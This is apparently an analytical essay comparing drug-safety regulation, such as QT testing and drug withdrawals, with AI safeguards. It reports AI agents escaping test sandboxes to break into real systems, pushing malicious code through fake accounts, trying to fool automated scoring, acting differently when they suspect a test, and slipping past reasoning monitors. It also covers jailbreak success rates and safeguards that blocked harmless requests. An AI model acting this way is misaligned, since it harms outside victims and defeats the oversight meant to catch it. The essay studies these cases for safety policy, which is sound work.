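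Reuters reporters tested the chatbot with photos of themselves and colleagues, and often told it that the person shown had not consented. It produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. Even if Grok had previously granted every such request, these results would give an e of only 0.18 and then 0.33 for people who used the chatbot directly. The tests were small, and the reporters chose the requests themselves. The limits seem to have worked better on Grok's public account, where Reuters found that the flood of images had stopped. That mattered because images posted there spread immediately, but anyone could still make an image in the chatbot and post it elsewhere.

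Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok the weekend after the first limit, without waiting to see whether the limits would work, and the Philippines followed. All three restored access within weeks, after the company promised better safeguards. Such a block is a temporary withdrawal in one country, and it also stops harmless uses of the chatbot. The blocks probably gave the company a stronger reason to act than another warning would have, although people can get around them with software that hides their location.

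### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

The EU banned the dangerous use. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI-generated sexual or intimate images of people who have not consented, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that the ban applies to AI systems that make images or videos of an identifiable person's intimate body parts or of sexually explicit acts.

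The rule for choosing between restriction and withdrawal is easy to apply to apps that do nothing else. Their legitimate benefit is close to zero, so no value of e could justify keeping them. Banning one use of a general image tool such as Grok's preserves the rest of its benefit, but the ban works only if the company can recognise and refuse the forbidden requests.

Early signs from the EU's ban on AI nudification are poor. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) notes that a new user of these sites needs only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and gets the first few images free.

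One day is too short to judge a law, but the ban may remain weak in some places. Each member state has to name an authority to enforce it, and The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were concerned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for this. Until an authority fines the operator or has the site blocked, a ban is only a warning to people who have already shown they don't care about consent. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of existing ones. She argues that the Digital Services Act, an older law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, should have helped prevent the Grok scandal.

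### Character.AI's age limit

Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI characters, moved from warnings to an enforced limit in about a year. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. The company added clearer notices that the characters weren't real people, a reminder after an hour of use and a more cautious model for users under 18. In March 2025 it began offering parents a weekly email listing how long their child had spent on the service and with which characters, but not the content of the chats.

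All these measures except the separate model depended on someone noticing a problem and acting on it. A lonely teenager who wants to keep talking can easily dismiss a reminder. The weekly email also required teenagers to enter a parent's address, so those with the most to hide could leave it out.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It first limited them to two hours a day, then lowered that limit. Users under 18 could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company said it would enforce the ban by estimating users' ages from their behaviour and asking for proof in doubtful cases, instead of relying only on the age they gave at sign-up.

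There is little public evidence of how much this has protected children. The company can count the accounts it has removed from open-ended chat, but not the children it has mistaken for adults or those who have moved to another chatbot. Suppose the age checks catch 80% of under-18s, and 30% of those caught switch to a service that is just as risky. The bar would then remove 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the risk, so e would be 0.56. That would probably be much better than a reminder, but the 80% and 30% are guesses. Researchers could replace them with estimates by surveying the same teenagers before and after such a change about all the chatbots they use.

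### How well safeguards hold against determined users

Some adults work much harder to get past safeguards than a child who gives a false age. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2025 that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested, though doing so was becoming harder. For one type of biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat the safeguards of one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

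Anthropic published figures in early 2025 that allow a rough estimate of e. It tested filters that check both users' requests and the model's answers. Of 10,000 artificial attempts to obtain dangerous information, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them, a reduction of about 95%. The filters refused very few additional harmless requests. When Anthropic then invited the public to try to defeat the system, four of 339 participants got through all eight stages.

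The 95% applies to a single attempt, and a determined user will make many. If each attempt has success rate s and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − s)^n

With s at 4.4%, a person who tries 20 times has about a 59% chance of success. Without the filters, success would be almost certain, so e for this person is only about 0.41. Real attempts aren't independent, since someone who fails once may keep failing for the same reason or may learn from the mistake. Even so, the same safeguard can have a very different e for different users, depending partly on how many times they try.

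Safeguards should therefore do most to reduce harms caused by many casual users, like the images that people made with Grok on impulse. They protect less well against a disaster that one skilled, patient person could cause. A developer can reduce that risk by watching for repeated attempts to bypass them and closing the accounts responsible, which a drug label can't do. But this works only while the model runs on the developer's servers, not when people run their own copies of an open-weight model.

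## Whether the danger can be seen in time

The QT interval lengthens before TdP begins, so doctors can stop dofetilide when a patient's QTc passes 500 ms. Few rare and deadly side effects give a warning that any clinic can measure. This warning also helps long before a drug goes on sale, because a few dozen volunteers can be enough to show that a drug lengthens the interval by 10 ms, while even large trials often miss a reaction as rare as TdP. AI developers have some warning signs too, but none as dependable.

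### The tests before approval

In May 2005 regulators and drug companies from the US, Europe and Japan adopted two guidelines through the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). S7B covers laboratory and animal studies, and E14 covers studies in people. E14 applies to most new drugs that reach the bloodstream, except large proteins such as antibodies, which are unlikely to affect ion channels.

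Testing under S7B starts with the hERG assay. Researchers take cells that contain the human hERG channel, measure the electric current through the channels and add the drug in rising concentrations. They can then calculate a safety margin:

Safety margin = concentration that halves the hERG current / highest active concentration expected in patients' blood

If a drug halves the current at 3,000 units and patients' blood will contain at most 50, the margin is 60. With a small margin, ordinary treatment could block many channels. Researchers also give the drug to animals, often dogs or monkeys, and record their ECGs to see whether the QT interval lengthens.

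The main test in people is the thorough QT study, which Ji, Johannesen and Garnett describe in *FDA's insights* (2025). Healthy volunteers take the new drug, a placebo or moxifloxacin, an antibiotic known to lengthen the QT interval a little. The dose of the drug must be large enough to produce the highest concentration likely in patients, including those who have weak kidneys or take an interacting medicine. Terfenadine, for example, was dangerous mainly at unusually high concentrations.

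The placebo allows researchers to subtract changes that would have happened anyway:

Drug effect = (QTc on drug − QTc before drug) − (QTc on placebo − QTc before placebo)

If the QTc rises by 9 ms on the drug and by 3 ms on placebo, the drug's effect is 6 ms. The researchers also test moxifloxacin, because if they can't detect its known effect, they can't trust a finding that the new drug has none.

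To pass, a drug needs more than an estimated effect below 10 ms. The study has to rule out an average effect that large with 95% confidence:

Estimated effect + 1.645 × standard error < 10 ms

The standard error measures how far off the estimate may be because the study included a limited number of people. If the standard error is 2 ms, a drug passes with an estimated effect of 6 ms (9.3 ms) but fails with an estimated effect of 8 ms (11.3 ms).

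This test is strict. Strauss, in *Update on the New ICH E14/S7B Q&As*, puts the threshold at an increase of only about 2% in the QT interval. An average rise of 10 ms doesn't endanger healthy volunteers, but the effect could be larger in a patient with heart disease who has more of the drug in the blood. Regulators can still approve a drug that fails. According to *A Conceptual Translational Bench-to-Bedside Cardiac Safety Framework*, the company may have to weigh the drug's benefits and risks more fully, do more ECG monitoring or give up the drug.

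### Fewer withdrawals and fewer drugs

Ji and colleagues write that no drug has left the US market because of TdP since the FDA adopted these guidelines. The claim is most likely to hold for drugs that had to undergo the tests before approval.

The tests may not be the only explanation. The FDA has approved several drugs that lengthen the QT interval, such as the leukaemia drug nilotinib, but with boxed warnings from the start. Regulators might also hesitate to withdraw a drug they had approved under the new system, because doing so would expose a weakness in that system. Still, terfenadine and cisapride both block the hERG channel strongly, so a modern hERG assay would almost certainly have revealed the danger before either went on sale.

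The FDA counted about 450 thorough QT studies after 2005. They cost companies more than $1 billion, or about $2.2 million each. Applied Clinical Trials' *An Alternative Path to TQT Studies* gives a typical price of $2 million to $4 million. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, as in the earlier examples, $1 billion is a reasonable price for preventing 100 deaths. The FDA had received reports of about 100 deaths among people taking cisapride.

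The greater loss may be the drugs that companies abandoned. European regulators issued advice on QT testing in 1997. Over the 18 months to November 1999, one major company found a QT effect in 11 of its new compounds, none of them designed to affect ion channels. It dropped eight and slowed work on the other three. Nobody knows how many of the eight would have caused TdP, or how many patients they would have helped.

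Strauss points out that E14 was supposed to show which drugs needed ECG monitoring in large trials, but that companies often stop developing a drug when they see a hERG or QT effect. *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR* (Iwan, Grisoni and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that, in the early years of the guidelines, companies abandoned up to 60% of new compounds that blocked the hERG channel. Some of those compounds may well have been safe.

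### False alarms and missed warnings

QT prolongation almost always comes before TdP, but most people whose QT interval lengthens never develop TdP. Some drugs block the hERG channel without causing TdP. Verapamil, a drug for angina and high blood pressure, is a potent hERG blocker, but it also blocks calcium channels, which makes early afterdepolarizations less likely. Ranolazine's effect on the sodium current protects patients in a similar way. A company that looked only at the hERG channel would wrongly reject both drugs.

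An international project called CiPA, which began in 2013, tries to tell these drugs apart from the dangerous ones. Researchers measure a drug's effect on several types of ion channel and put the results into a computer model of a heart cell. They check the model's prediction in human heart muscle cells grown from stem cells. FDA scientists have also found features of the ECG that may distinguish a drug that blocks only the hERG channel from one with a compensating effect.

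Other researchers have been slow to follow. Iwan and colleagues found 155 studies that tried to predict a compound's effect on heart channels from its chemical structure, and 137 of them (88%) covered only the hERG channel. Judging a drug like verapamil by hERG block alone would overestimate its danger, even if the block were predicted perfectly.

Laboratory tests can also miss a real effect. *The Challenges of Predicting Drug-Induced QTc Prolongation in Humans* describes a comparison of laboratory, animal and human results for 150 drug candidates. The laboratory and animal tests rarely raised a false alarm about QT prolongation, but they missed many of the drugs that lengthened the interval in people. For 28 drugs, a human study found prolongation that the earlier tests had not predicted. Some drugs act indirectly, for instance through the nerves that control the heart, so a test of one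 channel can't reveal their effect.

The measurements in people also have to be good. Pater (2005), in *Methodological considerations in the design of trials for safety assessment*, reports that cardiologists examined ECGs during terfenadine's development, apparently by eye or with callipers, but did not notice that the drug lengthened the QT interval. This lengthening was present years before the first recognised case of TdP.

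Newer methods get more information from fewer people. Instead of comparing average QTc values hour by hour, researchers can relate each measurement to the amount of drug in the blood at that moment. In its simplest form, the model is a straight line:

Drug effect = intercept + slope × concentration

If the intercept is zero and each unit of concentration adds 0.02 ms, a concentration of 300 would add 6 ms. Because every measurement helps to fit the line, studies that relied mainly on this method had 35 to 67% fewer participants, depending on their design. Companies can also avoid a separate study by collecting the data in the early trials where volunteers already take rising doses.

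Ji and colleagues reviewed the 424 QT study reports that the FDA assessed between 2016 and mid-2024:

| Approach | Main features | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough QT study | Placebo, moxifloxacin and a high dose | 47% |
| Substitute from early trials | Placebo and usually doses that produce twice the highest expected concentration | 26% |
| Alternative where neither is feasible | Often no placebo or moxifloxacin, and only normal doses | 27% |

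The share of thorough QT studies fell from 75% in 2016 to 41% in 2023, while the share of substitutes based on early trials rose from 6% to 39%. These substitutes are used mostly for cancer drugs, which are often too toxic to test in healthy volunteers. They give weaker evidence because, without a placebo, researchers can usually rule out only effects of about 20 ms or more.

Only 70 of the 424 reports (17%) concerned a drug that lengthened the QTc. The new methods have made it cheaper to clear drugs that don't. They help less with a drug like ranolazine, which lengthens the QTc without causing TdP, unless the company also studies the drug's effects on other channels.

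### Dangers that appear only after sale

Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely mainly on doctors, patients and companies to report harm, and they hear of only about 10 to 20% of reactions. Suppose a drug causes TdP in 1 of every 10,000 users. It would cause about 20 cases among the first 200,000 users, but the regulator would receive only two to four reports. Even the reported cases might look like ordinary heart disease, because TdP often stops before anyone records an ECG and leaves no trace that a doctor could find after a sudden death.

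The delay can therefore be long. More than four years passed between terfenadine's US approval and the first recognised case. Cisapride's danger was still not apparent when the FDA approved it, although it had been on sale in Europe for about five years. Ondansetron had been in use for about two decades before a thorough QT study confirmed what earlier reports had suggested and the FDA acted against the 32 mg dose.

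The patients in these cases may have had a long QT interval before they collapsed, but nobody had a reason to measure it, because doctors don't normally do an ECG before treating hay fever. After a drug is approved, a warning sign can protect patients only if someone knows to suspect that drug.

### What could serve as a QT interval for AI

The QT interval is a good warning sign because it changes before the harm occurs and is almost always long when TdP occurs. It is also useful because a drug affects the heart the same way whether or not anyone is testing the drug.

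AI developers look for danger at several stages. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The closest equivalent to a thorough QT study is an audit in which testers give a model a task and check whether it does something forbidden to complete it.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. The model worked in a sandbox, a closed computer environment, that the company had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Weakening the sandbox, like giving a high dose in a thorough QT study,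 makes a dangerous tendency easier to detect.

There is some evidence that such a test measures a real danger. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). So the model with the high rate in the sandbox also caused serious trouble outside one. But this is one model, whereas doctors learned to trust the QT interval by comparing many drugs with many cases of TdP.

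The UK incident also shows that testing an AI system can itself be dangerous. Volunteers in a QT study agree to a small risk, but the developer whom Mythos 5 targeted had no part in the test. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests afterwards. It resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and staff or software watching the tests as they ran, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

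A developer can also skip outside testing. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first model Anthropic released without sending it to the institute. A drug company can't skip QT testing if it wants to sell a new pill in the US.

### When a model recognises the test

The 3.1% result would be more reassuring if Mythos 5.2 couldn't tell a test from real use. Anthropic found that it voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. In UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

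Anthropic also looked for cases where a model suspected a test but didn't say so. An investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity, and another AI model scored each test conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test seemed to have influenced a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

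A simple formula shows why this matters. Let q be the share of test scenarios in which the model recognises a test, t its rate of misbehaviour in those scenarios and u its rate in the rest:

Measured rate = q × t + (1 − q) × u

The measured rate is 3.1%. If recognising a test makes no difference, u is also 3.1%. If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, u depends on q:

- If q is 43%, u = 3.1% / 0.57 = 5.4%.
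- If q is 96%, u = 3.1% / 0.04 = 78%.

These are illustrations, because the percentages come from different tests. The last one is also very pessimistic, since a model that considers whether it is being tested may still think a test unlikely or behave the same way regardless. But the range is so wide that we can infer little about real use from the measured rate alone. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic reported how often awareness occurred but gave almost no estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

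A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse as a result, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the UK incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with models from other companies.

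They recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This is sensible, because a model that mistakes real people for simulations can hurt them. AI tests and QT tests therefore have opposite weaknesses. A good QT study is very reassuring when it finds no effect, but an effect it finds may be a false alarm. If a model can recognise tests, its misbehaviour is fairly strong evidence of danger, but its good behaviour is only weak evidence of safety.

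XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by suppressing the internal signals linked to test awareness and running the same scenarios again. They could also use a positive control, as heart-rhythm trials do with moxifloxacin, by training a model to misbehave in secret and then auditing it. If they missed the misbehavior, they would know not to rely on a clean result from the same audit on another model.

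### Finding and reporting AI incidents

If tests before release can't be fully trusted, noticing harm quickly afterwards matters more. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". California's law gives the largest developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These rules are stricter than those for US doctors, for whom reporting a drug's side effects is usually voluntary.

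But the company has to find the incident first. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case there, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

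Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. No drug regulator could re-examine every patient who had ever taken cisapride. Complete records also let a company calculate a rate, which the FDA can't do from its reports of side effects. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that one type of unwanted action, taken to finish users' tasks, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

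These advantages have limits. The company that runs the search may lose money or face a fine because of what it finds, so outsiders need some way to check the results. People who run open-weight models on their own computers don't normally send the developer any records. Many harms also happen outside the conversation. A transcript may contain bad medical advice, but it won't show whether the user followed it and became ill.

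Near misses are another gap, because the EU defines a serious incident by harm such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. A model that reads a few files outside its sandbox may cause none of these, but the behavior could be an early sign of something worse. One of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 do this during outside testing, and Anthropic published the case even though it rated the severity as low. Reports of warning signs were also useful to the FDA, since many of the reports it received about cisapride described QT prolongation rather than an arrhythmia.

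### Utah's staged release of an AI prescriber

Another way to see danger in time is to release a system slowly and watch the first users closely, as hospitals do when patients start dofetilide. Utah is trying this with an AI system from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

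| Stage | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample each week |

The pilot also limits the system to pre-approved treatments, all of which patients apply to the skin, and excludes cases of severe acne. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

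The reviewing doctors can spot a bad prescription before it does lasting damage. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. If that holds, doctors would disagree with up to four of the first 100 prescriptions and up to 20 of the next 500. In the first stage they can correct a mistake before the patient gets the medicine, but in the second they may find it a day late, which will rarely matter for an acne cream.

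These patient numbers are too small to reveal rare harms. If none of the first 100 patients had a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. A reaction that affects 1 in 10,000 patients would have only about a 6% chance of appearing among 600. The later stage will therefore matter more for detecting rare problems, and the number of users could grow quickly because subscriptions start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

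It's also unclear whether Utah can authorise all of this alone. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether the system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began, and whether federal law allows software to prescribe.

If Utah extended the pilot to medicines taken by mouth, a weekly sample would no longer be enough for some of them. An antibiotic such as azithromycin can be a reasonable choice for a patient's infection and still cause TdP. The reviewing doctor could miss that danger unless the system had also recorded the patient's other medicines, heart history and, if the patient was at higher risk, a recent ECG.

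## Who is harmed, how widely, and whether the decision can be undone

If Utah's AI prescriber recommends the wrong acne cream, the patient who asked for treatment gets the rash. Drugs, too, usually harm the patient who sought treatment. Drug regulators rely on this, on harm occurring in separate cases, and on being able to reverse a decision to withdraw a drug, but AI systems can lack all three features.

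### What drug regulators can take for granted

The person at risk from a drug is usually the person it is meant to help. A patient with atrial fibrillation can be told about the risk of TdP, weigh it against years of symptoms and refuse dofetilide. Consent is often less perfect, as when parents decide for children or someone who takes a leftover terfenadine tablet may have forgotten the warning. But even these patients could benefit from the drug.

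One patient's TdP also doesn't make another patient's more likely, so doubling a drug's users roughly doubles the deaths, which come a few at a time. The FDA had 12 reports about cisapride's effects on the heart five years before it had 341, so it had time to try milder measures.

A regulator can also end a drug's sale and later reverse the decision. Once the maker stops supplying the drug and pharmacies send back their stock, few patients can still get it. If the evidence changes, the drug can return, as sertindole did. Nobody can undo the deaths that came before a withdrawal or the suffering of patients who went without a useful drug.

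### When outsiders bear the risk

The basic rule is to keep a product if its benefit per user exceeds the harm per user that remains after restrictions. Suppose a product has a million users and causes ten deaths a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the harm is $100 per user. Suppose also that half the users gain $390 each over the best alternative and the other half gain $10, so the average benefit is $200.

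If users bear the risk themselves and understand it, those who gain $10 from the product will stop using it, because they would be taking on $100 of risk. The other half will continue, for a total net benefit of $145 million. If all the deaths fall on outsiders, no user has a selfish reason to stop, so everyone continues and the net benefit is only $100 million. Consent is therefore useful as well as fair, because it tends to limit a dangerous product to the people who gain most from it.

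The rule would still keep the product in both cases. Many people would object that the outsiders gain nothing and never agreed to the risk. A regulator could allow for this by counting harm to outsiders more heavily, with a weight w:

Keep the product if b > (1 − e) × (harm per user to users + w × harm per user to outsiders)

If w is 3, the $100 of harm counts as $300, and the regulator should withdraw the product unless restrictions remove more than a third of the risk. There is no agreed value for w. A very high value would mean banning cars, because they kill pedestrians. Most countries instead require drivers to have a licence and insurance. Requiring AI developers to compensate their victims could similarly make up for some of the missing consent.

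### One fault in every copy

Patients differ, and torsades de pointes (TdP) is rare partly because it usually takes a combination of risk factors, such as low potassium and a second medicine. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a situation that triggers a fault in one copy will probably trigger it in many others. An update can also bring a new fault to every user within days, as happened when GPT-4o became overly flattering.

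Suppose two products each have a million users and cause an average of ten deaths a year. The first product's deaths occur in separate incidents. The second has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a single fault that affects every copy at once and kills 10,000 people.

| | Separate failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths a year | 10 | 10 |
| Deaths in a typical year | About 10 | 0 |
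| Chance of more than 20 deaths in a year | 0.16% | 0.1% |
| Chance of more than 100 deaths in a year | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| Deaths in the worst case | Rarely above 20 | 10,000 |

The rule uses only the average, so it treats these products the same. But the shared fault would be much harder to manage. A regulator would soon have reports about the first product to investigate. The second would probably produce no reports for decades, and its first report might be of the disaster.

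### How much weight the worst case deserves

Ten thousand deaths at once do more damage than the same number spread over many years, because hospitals run out of beds and essential services may fail. This is a good reason to include those further effects in h, the size of the harm, rather than to give the worst case extra weight. A disaster from which a society couldn't recover would have an enormous h even without that weight.

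Another argument is that nobody can estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance well. If experts think the true chance is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 200, and the expected number of deaths is about 50 a year instead of 10. The company may also have too little reason to be careful, because it can't pay more in compensation than it owns. It would pay full compensation for ten deaths but perhaps only a small part of what it owed for 10,000.

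However, someone who dies in an isolated accident loses as much as someone who dies in a disaster. A regulator that counted each death in a disaster as three would prefer a product that caused 25 separate deaths a year to one whose shared fault caused disasters that killed an average of ten people a year. That choice would lead to an average of 15 more deaths a year. People can also imagine a catastrophe for almost any technology, and withdrawing a product can cause one too, for instance if hospitals lose the tool that protects their computers from attack.

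It seems best to start by counting all the effects of a disaster and using a cautious estimate of its probability. Giving the disaster extra weight beyond this is easiest to justify when the victims are outsiders and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off some of the safeguards that its public models have, to measure the models' full ability. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

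OpenAI learned late of its models' role in the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried that the intruder had affected its data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility two days later. OpenAI (2026) also found that its models had used four accounts on four other online services during the attack.

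Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' records and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board and that 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had first thought the agents were looking for the answers to their test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked in order to fool it.

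Anthropic's incidents were smaller. It began looking for them after OpenAI's announcement, and the table summarises the four it found, using Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the company's later assessment:

| Claude model | Who was affected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations | The model broke in after it was unable to abort its task |
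| Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target | The model copied user data and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran malicious software the model had published | The model got into a security company's systems; the software was online for about an hour |
| Internal research model | A company unrelated to the test | The model broke in, then stopped when it concluded the target was real |

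None of the victims had agreed to take part in a test, and they had no use for its results. A patient who feels faint can at least stop taking a drug and call a doctor, but two of the organisations didn't notice the intrusion until Anthropic told them.

The incidents also show how much correlation between failures matters. In Anthropic's first search, 6 of 141,006 test runs had led to an intrusion, or about 1 in 23,500. That is similar to the rate of TdP with some non-cardiac drugs, although many of the runs may have had no route to the internet. At OpenAI, 58% of the agents that used the message board joined the attack, many after reading what others had discovered. Even Anthropic's six intrusions weren't fully independent. The agents didn't communicate, but four attacked the same company because they were given the same test, which contained a confusing name.

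Anthropic at first saw its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had been told they had no internet access. It later judged them more serious, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a simulation of one such test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. If 1,000 copies of a newer model met that situation on the same day, about 300 might act harmfully.

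The company thinks this is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. It also found that the safeguards on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. But one newer type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor, like the model, to treat the environment as simulated. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks let only 1% through if they fail independently, but still 10% if they fail for the same reason, so adding safeguards may raise e much less than a developer expects.

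Both companies responded by restricting their own research. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the most capable model involved, a prototype it had never planned to release. It also said it had paused training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Anthropic paused some training, specifically reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

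Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem, and later paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), software now watches tests as they run and blocks attempts to escape. Outside testers must isolate their systems, tell the model exactly what it may attack, and check that each exercise can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it.

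*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two further escapes in August and that one agent had broken into a real website. Taking a product off sale wouldn't have prevented incidents like these, because they happened in tests. For the same reason, the European Commission's planned investigations raise an awkward legal question.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos

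Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models resembles the restricted distribution of a drug. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it believed that AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Project Glasswing*, its limited-access programme, was meant to give defenders a head start. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never published a model's safety documentation without putting the model on sale.

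The risk of a general release of Mythos would have fallen mostly on people who don't use the model, and a flaw in one popular program can expose millions of computers at once. But limited access could also make those people safer, if Apple or Microsoft uses the model to repair its software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven partners, including those two companies, Google and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws.

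Anthropic then quickly widened access, inviting about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted partners. The latest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share the same underlying model. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

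Some critics thought Anthropic released the model too soon. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) adds that the release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public. A company preparing to sell shares has a strong reason to judge its own safeguards good enough, though the timing doesn't prove that money drove the decision.

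Others thought access was too narrow. The programmer Simon Willison argued that the Hugging Face attack was the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models harms software security. OpenAI's agents had fewer safeguards than its public models, while Hugging Face's defenders investigated with open-source models. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders only after the attack. Restricting a model to protect outsiders can therefore make it harder for some of them to defend themselves.

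Fable's safeguards also annoyed people who made harmless requests. The founder of one software company told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of them. Anthropic later loosened the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. Fewer interventions should raise the benefit, but Anthropic would need to show that e hasn't fallen.

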